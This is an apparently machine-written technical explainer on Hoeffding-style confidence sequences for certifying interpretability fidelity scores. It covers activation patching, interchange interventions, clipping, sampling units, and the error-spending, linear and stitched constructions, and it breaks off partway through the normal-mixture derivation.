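# Hoeffding-style confidence sequences for certifying interpretability fidelity scores

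## Fidelity scores and the problem of checking results as they come in

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs by studying the computations inside it. Researchers test an explanation by altering something inside the network and checking whether the network then behaves as the explanation predicts. Each test yields a fidelity score between 0 and 1, and the average of many scores measures how good the explanation is. A Hoeffding-style confidence sequence puts error bars around that average. Their width depends only on the range of the score and the number of tests so far, and they stay correct even if researchers watch the average while the tests run and decide along the way when to stop. Researchers can use them to certify a claim such as "fidelity is at least 0.90", with at most a small, stated probability of certifying a false claim.

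### Explanations, interventions and scores

A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of units. Each unit computes a number, called its activation, from the activations before it. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) divides explanations of such networks into two broad classes. Some are simpler models that should behave like the original, such as a pruned network (one with most of its units deleted), a compressed network, or a causal model written by hand. Others are claims about parts of the network, for instance that a particular set of attention heads (the components of a language model that carry information from one word to another) produces a particular behaviour. A circuit, a small subnetwork that researchers believe carries out one task, can fall into either class, depending on whether they run it as a model in its own right or treat it as a list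 of the parts that matter.

Watching the network on ordinary inputs is a weak check on any of these. A small model may give the same answers as the large one but compute them differently, and a component may be active whenever a behaviour occurs without contributing to it. Researchers therefore use interventions, which are deliberate changes to a model's internal state during a run.

Suppose a network classifies images of handwritten digits, and a researcher proposes a smaller model that keeps only 20 of the units in one layer. The researcher runs the network on an image of a 3, but partway through overwrites some of those 20 units with the activations they had on an image of an 8. The researcher then makes the matching swap in the small model. The test scores 1 if the two models output the same digit and 0 if they don't. It measures whether the small model responds to the swap as the network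 does, so the shared output can be any digit, not just a 3 or an 8. Interpretability researchers call this test an interchange intervention.

Activation patching suits claims about parts. Take the prompt "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI, tends to complete with "Mary". A convenient measure of the behaviour is the logit difference: the raw score that the model assigns to "Mary" as the next word, minus the one that it assigns to "John". The researcher runs the model on this clean prompt and on a corrupted one, in which Mary does the giving, and then runs the corrupted prompt once more with the activations of the proposed heads copied in from the clean run. The fidelity score is the share of the behaviour that comes back:

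recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

If the logit difference is 3 on the clean run, −3 on the corrupted run and 1.8 on the patched run, the recovery is 4.8/6, or 0.8. Researchers set values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1, which can change the average score.

The swap test produces only 0 or 1, while patching can produce any score from 0 to 1, but statistically they are the same kind of experiment. In both, the researcher draws an input and an intervention at random from declared distributions and records a score in [0,1]. The claim is about the target mean, which is the expected score over those distributions, and the average of the scores so far estimates it. (For the swap test, Asiaee records disagreements and subtracts their average from 1 at the end, which doesn't change the width of any interval.) Asiaee describes the typical workflow as sampling a few thousand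 inputs and a few thousand interventions and reporting a single number, without stating how far it might be from the target mean.

### An interval for a number of tests fixed in advance

Hoeffding's inequality supplies such a statement, and it asks for very little: the scores must be independent, and they must lie in a known range. The shape of their distribution does not matter. In the two-sided form that MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* gives, for a sum S of n independent variables, each lying between a lower limit a and an upper limit b of its own,

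P(|S − E[S]| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2t² / Σ(b − a)²)

where E[S] is the expected value of the sum. For fidelity scores every range b − a equals 1, so the sum in the denominator is simply n. A deviation of t in the sum is a deviation of ε = t/n in the average, and in terms of ε the bound on the right becomes 2 exp(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ, the error probability that the researcher is willing to accept, and solving for ε gives the half-width of the interval:

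half-width = √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

With probability at least 1 − δ, the average of n scores lies within √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) of the target mean. For 1,000 tests and δ = 0.05, this half-width is √(3.69/2,000), or about 0.043, so an average of 0.94 gives an interval from 0.897 to 0.983. The half-width shrinks only with the square root of n, from 0.136 after 100 tests to 0.0136 after 10,000.

The derivation treats n as a constant, so the researcher must choose it before seeing any scores. Asiaee warns that the formula does not justify checking repeatedly and stopping once the result looks favourable.

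### What repeated looks do to the guarantee

The lower end of the interval in the example is 0.003 below a threshold of 0.90. A researcher might well run another 100 tests. Suppose the average rises to 0.942. At 1,100 tests the half-width is 0.041, so the lower end of the interval is 0.901. The researcher then stops and reports, with 95% confidence, a fidelity of at least 0.90.

The 95% confidence level no longer holds, even though nobody has obviously cheated. If the second look had disappointed, there would presumably have been a third and a fourth, so the procedure tends to end at a sample size where the average happens to be high. Its chance of error is the chance that at least one of the intervals along the way misses the target mean, which can be much larger than the chance that a given interval misses. If each look used a fresh batch of scores and each interval missed exactly 5% of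 the time, ten looks would produce at least one miss with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Successive looks at a running average share most of their data, so the misses cluster and the chance of at least one miss rises more slowly, but it still keeps rising with more looks.

Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018) simulated the effect in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*. They ran 10,000 replications of up to 100,000 draws each, using Rademacher variables, which are fair coin flips scored +1 or −1. For several kinds of 95% interval, they tracked the cumulative miscoverage, which is the share of replications in which the interval had missed the true mean at least once so far. Two of the methods were fixed-n intervals, one based on Hoeffding's inequality and the other on the normal approximation from the central limit theorem. The first is correct at a single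 sample size and the second approximately so, but both accumulate misses under continued monitoring. *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation* (2022) cites this simulation as showing that the cumulative miscoverage of fixed-n intervals grows to 1 if the monitoring never ends. It also reports a similar experiment of 250 runs, in which the cumulative miscoverage of a fixed-n interval designed for data with occasional extreme values passed the nominal 5% early on.

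The law of the iterated logarithm, a theorem about how large the fluctuations of random sums become, explains this. A fixed-n interval extends the same number of standard errors from the average at every sample size. That number is 1.96 for the normal approximation at 95%, and about 2.7 for Hoeffding's inequality when the scores are coin flips. Measured in standard errors, the running average's largest deviations from the true mean grow like √(2 ln ln n), which has no upper limit. As long as the scores vary at all, the average will deviate by more than any fixed number of standard errors infinitely often, though the time of the first miss is random.

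But √(2 ln ln n) grows very slowly. At 100,000 draws it is only 2.2, which is more than the 1.96 of the normal approximation but less than the 2.7 of Hoeffding's inequality. The theorem strictly concerns the limit, but this suggests that repeated checks affect Hoeffding intervals less than normal ones at the sample sizes of a real evaluation. Coin flips are also the hardest case, because no other variable with the same range has a larger variance, and the scores of a good explanation cluster near 1 and vary much less. A researcher who checks Hoeffding intervals a few times may therefore be running only a small risk. But a certificate must state that risk as a number, and the fixed-n formula does not provide one.

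The same problem arises outside interpretability. Howard and colleagues' main example is A/B testing, which internet companies use to compare versions of a product. These companies often monitor results continuously with methods that assume a fixed sample size, although statisticians have written about the resulting errors since at least the 1960s.

### Intervals that hold at every sample size

The remedy is to ask for more from the start. Write θ for the target mean and C_n for the interval after n tests. A fixed-n method satisfies

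for every n: P(θ lies in C_n) ≥ 1 − δ

whereas a confidence sequence, in the definition that Howard and colleagues use, satisfies

P(for every n, θ lies in C_n) ≥ 1 − δ

The only difference is that "for every n" has moved inside the probability. In the first line, the interval at each sample size has a 5% chance of missing, and the misses may fall in different runs of the experiment. In the second, the chance that any interval in the infinite series misses is at most 5%.

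Requiring that all the intervals in the series contain θ with probability at least 1 − δ is equivalent to requiring that the one interval a researcher reports contain θ with at least that probability, whatever rule the researcher uses for stopping. The rule may use all the scores so far but none that are still to come, and the sample size at which it halts is called a stopping time. Ramdas (2018) proves the equivalence in a few lines in *Confidence sequences*. If the reported interval misses θ, then some interval in the series has missed, and a confidence sequence keeps the probability of that at most δ. For the converse, consider the rule "stop at the first n for which C_n misses θ". No researcher could follow it without knowing θ, but θ is a fixed number, so the rule still defines a stopping time. Under this rule, the interval at stopping misses θ exactly when some interval in the series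 does. A guarantee that holds for all stopping times holds for this one, so the probability that any interval misses θ is at most δ.

The first half of the argument holds even if the researcher knows the later scores when deciding which interval to report. A researcher can run 5,000 tests, look back over the record and report the interval at test 3,200 because it was the most flattering, and the guarantee still covers that interval. Methods with this property are called anytime-valid.

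To certify a score, the researcher stops when the lower end of C_n first reaches the threshold, say 0.90. If the target mean is below 0.90, that interval does not contain it, and the probability that this ever happens, at any sample size, is at most δ.

### Supermartingales and Ville's inequality

Intervals can meet this requirement and still be useful, even though they have infinitely many chances to fail and the total probability of error is limited to 5%. One reason comes from the theory of gambling.

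A sceptic claims that a simplified model agrees with the original network in at most 90% of swap tests. A gambler starts with a capital of 1 and, before each test, bets 45% of their current capital on agreement, at odds that would be fair if the rate were exactly 90%. At those odds, an agreement multiplies the capital by 1.05 and a disagreement multiplies it by 0.55. If the rate is 90%, the expected multiplier is 0.9 × 1.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 1, so the expected capital after the next test equals the current capital, whatever has happened before. A process with this property is called a martingale. If the rate is only 80%, the expected multiplier drops to 0.95. A supermartingale is a process whose expected next value, given everything so far, is never more than its present value. So if the sceptic is right, the gambler's capital is a supermartingale that starts at 1 and never goes negative.

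Ville's inequality limits how lucky such a player can get. For a supermartingale M that starts at 1 and never goes negative,

P(M_n ≥ 1/δ for some n) ≤ δ

With δ = 0.05, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching a capital of 20, however long they play. Suppose the gambler quits on first reaching 20, or at a fixed deadline if that comes first. Quitting early cannot make an unfavourable game favourable, so the expected final capital is still at most 1. If p is the probability of reaching 20 by the deadline, the expected final capital is also at least 20p, because capital is never negative. Hence p is at most 1/20. This holds for every deadline, however distant, so it also holds without one. Markov's inequality, which bounds how often a nonnegative quantity can be large, gives the same bound for one value of n chosen in advance, and Ville's inequality gives it for all n at once.

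If the gambler reaches 20, either the sceptic is wrong or something has happened that had at most a 5% chance. Sixty-two agreements in a row would be enough. If the true agreement rate is 97%, the gambler would need roughly a hundred tests.

To turn games into intervals, one plays a separate game against every candidate value of the target mean and rejects a candidate once the capital in its game reaches 1/δ. The probability that the capital ever reaches 1/δ in the game against the true value is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ the true value is never rejected, and the candidates that remain after each test form a confidence sequence, whose width depends on the bets.

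These ideas are much older than their use on neural networks. *On the history of martingales in the study of randomness*, by Bienvenu, Shafer and Shen, describes how Jean Ville brought martingales into probability theory in the 1930s. Ville defined a martingale as the capital of a gambling strategy, and used it to improve on Richard von Mises's account of what makes a sequence random. His thesis and book appeared in 1939. Wassily Hoeffding published his inequality in 1963. Howard and colleagues trace confidence sequences to at least a 1967 paper by Darling and Robbins, which gave them for means, variances and medians.

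## Fixing the score, its range and its target

A confidence sequence covers one fixed number, so the researcher has to say exactly which number before running the first test. In Asiaee's notation it is

θ = E[Y(X, I)]

Here X is an input from the declared distribution D, I is an intervention from the declared distribution Π, and Y(X, I) is the score of the test that combines them. In the swap test, Y records disagreement, so fidelity is 1 − θ, and "fidelity is at least 0.90" means "disagreement is at most 0.10". A researcher who changes D, Π or the formula for Y partway through is then estimating a different θ, and can't use the earlier scores to estimate it.

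### Declaring the inputs and interventions

In the swap test, D is a distribution over images and Π is a recipe for swaps. Asiaee's experiments use a network trained on the MNIST handwritten digits, with 512 units in its second hidden layer. One of the small models keeps the 256 units whose activations vary most. Each test picks a second image at random, and each of the 256 units has probability p of having its activation swapped for the one it has on that image. At p = 0.1, about 26 units change and the estimated fidelity is 0.990. At p = 0.5, about 128 units change and the estimate drops to 0.689. Because the same small model gets such different estimates, its fidelity score means little without the value of p.

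Patching experiments often fix the set of heads in advance, so Π always returns the same intervention and only the prompts vary. But an intervention also includes the values that the researcher writes into the network, and these can greatly affect the score. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found this in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* for the circuit that GPT-2 Small uses to complete sentences like the one about Mary and John. To test a circuit, researchers usually ablate the rest of the network by overwriting its activations, for instance with values from other prompts. The discoverers of this circuit used averages over several prompts and reported that the circuit retains 87% of the model's logit difference. Miller and colleagues got lower scores when they used activations from a single other prompt, and substantially higher scores when they ablated the connections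 between components instead of whole components. The score also rose with the number of prompts in the average, so that set of prompts is part of Π and the researcher should fix it beforehand. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *CircuitKIT*, a software library for circuit analysis, cite this work to warn that changing the ablation method can also reverse the ranking of the algorithms that find circuits.

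D needs to be specified with the same care. In Miller and colleagues' tests, prompts that mention the correct name second scored higher than prompts that mention it first. The proportion of each type in D therefore changes θ, even though the task looks the same to a human reader.

### Which metrics stay between 0 and 1

Interchange intervention accuracy, the average result of the swap test, needs no adjustment because every test scores 0 or 1. But it is coarse, since it ignores any change in the output probabilities that leaves the most likely digit the same. Some researchers prefer a finer measure such as the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and has no upper limit. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024), for example, defines circuit faithfulness as the expected value of a score for each example, which is the form that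 θ requires, but the scores it allows include the KL divergence. A researcher who wants a fine measure with a natural upper limit could instead use the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two lists of probabilities and never exceeds 1.

Activation-patching recovery is a ratio, and nothing confines a ratio to [0,1]. The same goes for circuit faithfulness. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, define it as

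f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is a logit difference, N is the full network, C is the network with everything outside the circuit ablated, and ∅ is the network with everything ablated. The formula has the same shape as the one for recovery, with ∅ in place of the corrupted run. A circuit can score above 1 if the rest of the network normally holds the behaviour back, and below 0 if the circuit alone favours the wrong answer. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a circuit with a faithfulness of 3.48. On single prompts the values can be far more extreme: Miller and colleagues found several in the tens of thousands of percent.

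Small denominators produce many of these extremes. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) studied how far faithfulness lies from its ideal value of 1 on individual prompts. For one prompt about subject–verb agreement, the distance was 0.267 with a circuit of 31 connections and rose to around 80 with a larger circuit. Across prompts, the worst ratios tended to occur where the full model's response to the change of input was close to zero. The raw gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller on those prompts, so the division had inflated small discrepancies.

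It is sensible to restrict D to prompts on which the clean and corrupted runs differ by at least a stated amount. This rule uses only the unpatched runs, so it cannot favour prompts on which the explanation does well. It also removes prompts where the denominator is zero and the score is undefined, and the rare ones where the model itself leans towards the wrong answer and the denominator is negative. The certificate then applies only to prompts on which the model clearly shows the behaviour, and should include this restriction.

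### What clipping does to the target

Even with that restriction, a recovery can be 1.3 or −0.4. Clipping such values to 1 or 0 can move the average in either direction. Recoveries of 1.3 and 0.7 average 1.0 before clipping and 0.85 after, because the excess in one test no longer offsets the shortfall in the other. Recoveries of −0.4 and 1.0 average 0.3 before clipping and 0.5 after, because a patch that pushes the model the wrong way now counts the same as one that does nothing.

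Clipping scores at 1 is safe when certifying a minimum, because it can only lower the mean. If no recovery is negative, a certificate for the clipped mean therefore also holds for the unclipped mean. Clipping at 0 can hide harm, because it raises negative recoveries to 0. If the clipped mean is at least 0.90, at most 10% of tests can have zero or negative recovery, since each of those scores 0 and no test scores more than 1. But the certificate doesn't limit how negative those recoveries are.

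Whether a recovery of 1.3 should get full marks depends on the claim. Mueller and colleagues separate two goals that "faithfulness" often covers. They reward high values of f when the goal is to find the components that help performance, and penalise any distance from 1 when the goal is to find all the components that affect it. A bounded score for the second goal is 1 − min(1, |1 − f|), which gives 0.7 to both 1.3 and 0.7. Recoveries of 1.3 and 0.7 therefore average 1.0, 0.85 or 0.7, depending on whether the researcher leaves them unchanged, clips them to [0, 1] or uses this score.

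Asiaee considers clipping often acceptable because extreme outliers may reflect interventions that push the network into states it never normally reaches. Wu and colleagues' results on small denominators also support this view, but they do not show that all the variation is harmless. In Miller and colleagues' data, the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, which a few bad denominators cannot explain.

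A researcher who wants to keep more of the information can clip to a wider range, say −1 to 2, and rescale with (f + 1)/3. This makes the half-width on the original scale three times as large at every sample size. Restoring the narrower half-width takes about nine times as many tests, which is a lot of extra testing to distinguish a recovery of −0.4 from one of 0.

### Averages of ratios and ratios of averages

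Two studies can get different "faithfulness" scores from the same runs because they average at different steps. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 0.6. The two ratios are 0.75 and 1.2, with a mean of 0.975. Averaging the logit differences before dividing gives 1.8/2.25, or 0.8. This ratio of means gives most of the weight to prompts where the full model's logit difference is large, instead of counting every prompt equally as the mean of ratios does.

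The published 87% for the GPT-2 circuit is a ratio of means. Miller and colleagues recomputed it as a mean of ratios and got a substantially higher score. *The Validation Gap* (2025), a study of arithmetic in language models, uses the mean of ratios and adds connections to a circuit until that mean falls between 99% and 101%. Wu and colleagues argue that a measure over many prompts should be more lenient towards prompts with a weak response, which favours something closer to the ratio of means.

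Only the mean of ratios, once clipped, has the form E[Y(X, I)]. A ratio of means is not an average of scores from single tests, so a Hoeffding sequence does not apply to it directly, but a researcher can still certify that it reaches a threshold. Let c be the circuit's result on a prompt and m the model's. If the model's mean result is positive, the ratio of means is at least 0.90 exactly when the expected value of c − 0.9m is at least 0. A Hoeffding sequence applies to this expected value if c − 0.9m has a known range. Raw logit differences have no known range, but if c and m are differences between two probabilities, each lies between −1 and 1, so c − 0.9m lies between −1.9 and 1.9. The confidence sequence's half-width is then 3.8 times what it would be for a score in [0,1].

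### Why the data cannot supply the range

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2022), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, assume, as Hoeffding did, that the bounds are known. The smallest and largest values seen in some tests are not a safe substitute, because rare values can dominate a mean. Suppose a circuit recovers close to 100% of the behaviour on all but one prompt in 500, and on that one the ratio is −500, comparable in size to Miller and colleagues' outliers. The true mean is then about 0. In 200 tests, the chance of never drawing such a prompt is 0.998²⁰⁰, or 67%. A researcher who never draws one sees only values close to 1, and if they infer the range from those values, they will report a tight interval around 1.

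Clipping scores at 0 and 1 avoids this because the limits don't depend on the data. The one bad prompt in 500 then lowers the average by 0.002, and the target is explicitly the clipped mean. If a score has no natural limits, a researcher can choose them from a pilot run, provided they discard the pilot's scores and clip all later scores to the chosen limits.

### How much the choices matter

Asiaee ran a sensitivity experiment on swap tests, using swap probabilities of 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 and three measures of disagreement. These were the 0–1 loss, which counts only whether the two models output different digits, a clipped KL divergence, and a clipped L₂ distance, the straight-line distance between two lists of outputs. At swap probabilities up to 0.2, all the fidelity estimates lay between 0.94 and 0.99, and their intervals, each 0.067 wide, overlapped. The experiment could have missed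 differences of a few hundredths between the measures at these probabilities.

At a swap probability of 0.5, the two measures clearly differed. Fidelity was 0.674 under the 0–1 loss and 0.578 under the clipped KL divergence, and the two intervals were about 0.03 apart. More tests would not reconcile the figures, because they are estimates of different targets. The swap probability had an even larger effect than the choice of measure. Raising it from 0.2 to 0.5 lowered fidelity under the 0–1 loss by more than 0.26, compared with the difference of 0.096 between the two measures. Asiaee recommends reporting results for several intervention distributions, from weak to strong. For a certificate, the researcher also has to name the distribution it will be based on before seeing the results.

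### What counts as one test

Suppose a researcher has 50 prompts and patches 100 randomly chosen sets of heads on each. The 5,000 scores are not independent tests of a claim about prompts in general, because some prompts are harder for the explanation than others, and the 100 scores from one prompt share its difficulty. In the extreme case where the score depends only on the prompt, the last 99 interventions on each prompt give the same score as the first.

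The confidence sequences in Waudby-Smith and Ramdas require only that the expected value of the next score, given all the earlier ones, is always θ. This is a weaker condition than independence, but repeated use of a prompt violates even this, because after ten low scores from a hard prompt, the researcher should expect an eleventh low score from it.

Averaging the 100 scores of each prompt into one solves the problem, because the 50 averages are independent, lie in [0,1] and have the right mean. But the sample size is then 50 instead of 5,000, which makes the interval much wider. Asiaee's error-spending sequence, which gives each sample size its own share of the error probability, has a half-width of 0.046 at n = 5,000 and δ = 0.05, and about 0.35 at n = 50. Even if every score were 1, the lower end of the interval would be about 0.65, and the researcher could not certify 0.90.

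Evaluators of language models face the same problem when a test asks several questions about one passage. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which estimate from the data how strongly the scores within a group move together. A group counts as one observation if its scores agree perfectly, and each question counts as a separate observation if the scores are unrelated. But the width of a Hoeffding sequence depends only on the range and the number of independent units, so the half-width for the 50 averages is 0.35 however weakly the scores within a prompt are related.

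The better design uses a fresh prompt for every intervention. Patching requires a clean and a corrupted run for each prompt, plus a patched run for each intervention. The original plan therefore takes 5,100 runs, while 5,000 interventions on fresh prompts take 15,000. This is about three times the computation, but it reduces the half-width from 0.35 to 0.046.

Whether grouping matters also depends on the claim. *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (2017) argues that the right standard error depends on how the researcher drew the sample and on which population the conclusion is about. If the claim concerns only those 50 prompts, D is the uniform distribution over them. A researcher who draws one of the 50 prompts and an intervention at random for each test then has 5,000 independent tests.

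When prompts are built from sentence templates, the sampling unit also depends on the claim. The prompts for the GPT-2 circuit come from 15 templates with different names filled in. For a claim about those 15 templates, each randomly generated prompt is a separate test. For a claim about how people phrase such sentences in general, the template would be the unit, n would be 15 and the half-width would be about 0.57. Even that interval would have no firm basis, because nobody drew the 15 templates at random from all possible phrasings. The distinction matters in practice because Wu and colleagues found that different templates for the same task activate different circuits in a model, sometimes with almost no overlap.

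### Working through a fixed list of prompts

Many benchmarks are finite lists of prompts. Mueller and colleagues, for instance, pair every prompt with fixed alternative inputs that supply the activations for patching. Once the researcher also fixes the circuit and the choice of alternative input, each prompt has a single fixed score. The target can then be the average score over all N prompts, and it makes sense to test them in random order without repeats.

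*On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) recounts that Hoeffding showed his inequality still holds for samples drawn without replacement. But the half-width depends only on the number of prompts drawn, n, and not on the number in the list, N. With a list of 1,000 prompts, it is 0.043 even after the last prompt, when the researcher knows the average exactly. *Tighter Confidence Intervals under Without Replacement Sampling via Empirical Rate Functions* (2026) describes a correction that Serfling published in 1974, which replaces n with n/(1 − (n − 1)/N). After 500 of the 1,000 prompts, the corrected interval is as narrow as one from 998 independent draws.

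Both of those results are for a sample size fixed in advance. A confidence sequence takes more care, because the expected next score is no longer θ. If the first scores are high, the remaining ones must average less than θ. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement*, correct for this. Before draw number i, the N − i + 1 remaining scores have an average of

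(Nθ − sum so far) / (N − i + 1)

Adding (sum so far)/(N − i + 1) to the new score therefore gives a quantity with expected value Nθ/(N − i + 1), a known multiple of θ whatever the earlier scores were. A supermartingale built from these adjusted scores then gives a Hoeffding-type confidence sequence.

The gain is small until the researcher has tested a large part of the list. For N = 1,000, the fixed-n version of their interval is about 5% narrower than the ordinary one after 100 prompts and 28% narrower after 500. Near the end of the list, simple arithmetic gives a tighter bound than either interval. If 950 of the 1,000 prompts average 0.95, the list average is at least 0.9025 even when the other 50 all score 0, so the researcher can certify 0.90 with no probability of error.

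These gains apply only to claims about the list. If the prompts are a random sample from a wider distribution and the claim is about that distribution, the ordinary confidence sequence applies, and the list's only effect is to cap n at N. The approach also does not suit the swap test with random masks. When the small model keeps 256 units, each image has 2²⁵⁶ possible masks, and a researcher can test only a tiny fraction of them.

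## Turning Hoeffding's inequality into a confidence sequence

Hoeffding's inequality covers one sample size, chosen in advance. Several constructions extend it to every sample size at once, and they give intervals of very different widths from the same scores. The simplest reapplies the inequality after every test, with a smaller error probability each time. The others start from the inequality's proof and differ mainly in how they choose its free parameter λ, which sets the sample size at which the interval is tightest.

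### Spending the error probability

By the union bound, the chance that at least one of several things goes wrong is at most the sum of their separate chances. A researcher can therefore give each sample size n its own error probability δ_n, compute the ordinary Hoeffding interval with δ_n in place of δ, and make sure that all the δ_n add up to δ. Asiaee uses

δ_n = 6δ / (π²n²)

The series 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to π²/6, so these shares add up to exactly δ. The half-width after n tests is

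√( ln(2/δ_n) / (2n) )

which for δ = 0.05 is √((4.19 + 2 ln n)/(2n)). The interval after n tests misses the target mean θ with probability at most δ_n, so the probability that any interval ever misses is at most δ.

After 1,000 tests this error-spending sequence has a half-width of 0.095, more than twice the 0.043 of the fixed-n interval. Part of the excess arises because the first three sample sizes get 83% of the error probability. At δ = 0.05 their half-widths are all above 1, so their intervals cover the whole range from 0 to 1 and cannot miss the true value, and that probability is wasted. The rest comes from the union bound, which adds up the intervals' chances of missing as if no two ever missed together. The intervals after 1,000 and 1,001 tests share all but one score, so when one misses, the other usually does too.

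Looking less often removes much of the extra width. Suppose the researcher computes the interval only after every 100th test and gives the k-th look an error probability of 6δ/(π²k²). The tenth look comes at test 1,000, where the half-width drops from 0.095 to 0.066. The latest interval stays in force between looks, so the guarantee still holds whenever the researcher stops. The drawback is that a certificate the average would have justified at test 1,010 has to wait until test 1,100.

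### A straight line

The next construction uses Hoeffding's lemma, the main step in the proof of his inequality. If a score X lies in [0,1] and has mean θ, then for every real number λ

E[exp(λ(X − θ))] ≤ exp(λ²/8)

This follows from bounding the logarithm of the left-hand side as a function of λ. The function's second derivative at any λ is the variance X would have if its distribution were reweighted in favour of high scores (or low ones, for negative λ). The reweighted scores still lie in [0,1], and any variable in that range has variance at most 1/4. Since the function and its slope are both 0 at λ = 0, and its second derivative is at most 1/4, the function never exceeds λ²/8.

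So exp(λ(X − θ) − λ²/8) has an expected value of at most 1. Multiplying these factors over n tests gives

M_n = exp( λ Σ(X_i − θ) − λ²n/8 )

which is a supermartingale that starts at 1, like the gambler's capital in the bet against the sceptic. Take λ = 0.172 and the sceptic's claim that the agreement rate is 90%. Each agreement then multiplies the capital by 1.0136 and each disagreement by 0.854. If the claim is exactly right, the expected multiplier is 0.998. The game is slightly worse than fair, because the term λ²/8 has to be large enough for every distribution on [0,1].

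By Ville's inequality, M_n has a chance of at most δ/2 of ever reaching 2/δ. So the researcher puts each candidate mean m in place of θ and rejects it once the capital reaches 2/δ. Taking logarithms and dividing by n, this happens when the running average exceeds m by at least

ln(2/δ) / (λn) + λ/8

A second game with −λ rejects candidates that are too high and uses the other half of δ. The expression above is therefore the half-width of a confidence sequence for any λ > 0 fixed beforehand. Multiplied by n, it becomes ln(2/δ)/λ + λn/8, which Howard and colleagues call a linear boundary because it is a straight line in n. A researcher who needs only the lower bound can drop the second game and replace ln(2/δ) with ln(1/δ).

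A large λ makes the first term small and the second large. To get the narrowest interval at a planned sample size n₀, the researcher sets

λ = √( 8 ln(2/δ) / n₀ )

For n₀ = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, this gives the 0.172 used in the example. The two terms are then equal at n₀, and their sum is √(ln(2/δ)/(2n₀)), the half-width of the fixed-n interval. The extra protection doesn't widen the interval at the planned size, because Hoeffding's inequality comes from applying Markov's inequality to M at n₀, and Ville's bound is no weaker.

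A confidence sequence would have allowed the researcher's second look after 1,100 tests, when the average had risen from 0.94 to 0.942. With a line tuned to 1,000 tests, the half-width at 1,100 is 0.041, so the lower end of the interval is 0.901. The certificate for 0.90 is therefore valid, provided the researcher chose λ before starting.

Away from n₀, the line's half-width is wider than the fixed-n one by the factor

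½ ( √(n/n₀) + √(n₀/n) )

This is 1.06 at half or double the planned size, 1.25 at a quarter or four times, and 1.74 at a tenth or ten times. The half-width stays above λ/8 (0.0215 in the example) however many tests follow, because the gambler keeps making the same bet. If the true mean is above m by g, the logarithm of the capital grows by λg − λ²/8 per test on average, which is positive only when g is greater than λ/8. The gambler loses money in the long run by betting against candidates closer to the true mean than that, so more data does not help to exclude them. Past about 25,000 tests, even the error-spending interval is narrower than this line's.

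λ must be chosen in advance because, for every sample size, some λ gives a line as narrow at that size as the fixed-n interval. A researcher who stops at test 1,740 and then picks the line tuned to 1,740 is in effect reporting the fixed-n interval, which does not control the error from repeated looks. The remaining constructions are valid ways to use more than one λ.

### Stitching lines together

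The first of these combines the line with error spending. Howard and colleagues divide the sample sizes into epochs that double in length: test 1, tests 2 and 3, tests 4 to 7, and so on. Each epoch gets its own share of δ and its own line, tuned to the middle of the epoch on a logarithmic scale. There are ten epochs up to test 1,023, so the union bound adds ten terms, compared with 1,023 for the error-spending sequence. Within an epoch, n is always within a factor of √2 of the size to which the line is tuned, so by the formula above, the line is at most 1.5% wider than the fixed-n interval with the same error probability.

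Numbering the epochs from k = 0, the share of epoch k is δ/h(k), where h is any increasing function for which

1/h(0) + 1/h(1) + 1/h(2) + … ≤ 1

Howard and colleagues' main example is h(k) = 3.11 (k + 1)^1.4. The constant 3.11 is the sum of 1/(k + 1)^1.4 over all epochs, so the shares add up to δ. The exponent must be greater than 1, because otherwise the sum is infinite and no constant can make the shares add up to δ.

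After n tests the epoch number k is at most log₂ n, so k + 1 is at most log₂(2n). Substituting this gives a smooth formula that covers all the lines:

half-width = 1.015 √( ln( 6.21 (log₂ 2n)^1.4 / δ ) / (2n) )

Here 6.21 is twice 3.11, since each side of the interval gets half the error probability. Rearranging and rounding the constants gives

half-width = 0.85 √( ( ln ln 2n + 0.72 ln(10.4/δ) ) / n )

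Howard and colleagues give this formula with 1.7 in place of 0.85 because theirs is for 1-sub-Gaussian observations, which satisfy Hoeffding's lemma with λ²/2 on the right instead of λ²/8. A score in [0,1] is 1-sub-Gaussian when doubled, so their formula gives the half-width for the doubled score, and halving that half-width gives the one for the score itself.

The sample size enters the numerator only through ln ln 2n, which rises from 1.67 after 100 tests to 2.29 after 10,000. By the law of the iterated logarithm, no confidence sequence for the mean of coin flips can shrink at a faster rate than √(ln ln n / n), so the stitched sequence has the best possible rate, though its constants are less good. After 1,000 tests its half-width is 0.065, about 50% more than the fixed-n interval's. Longer epochs would reduce the number of terms in the union bound, but each line would then have to cover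 sample sizes further from the one it is tuned to. Howard and colleagues don't recommend the stitched formula in practice unless a simple closed form is essential.

### Averaging over λ

The gambler can also use many values of λ at once by dividing the initial capital of 1 among many accounts and playing the same game in each with a different λ. When the candidate mean is correct, no account's expected capital increases, so the expected total doesn't increase either. The total is therefore also a supermartingale, and Ville's inequality applies to it without a union bound.

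For the normal-mixture sequence, the gambler spreads the capital over all real λ according to a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/ρ. Write S for the sum of the differences X_i − m, and v for n/4, the largest variance that a sum of n independent scores in [0,1] can have. The capital in an account is then exp(λS − λ²v/2), and averaging it over the Gaussian gives a total of

√( ρ/(v + ρ) ) × exp( S² / (2(v + ρ)) )

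The gambler rejects m once this total reaches 1/δ. Solving for S gives the boundary

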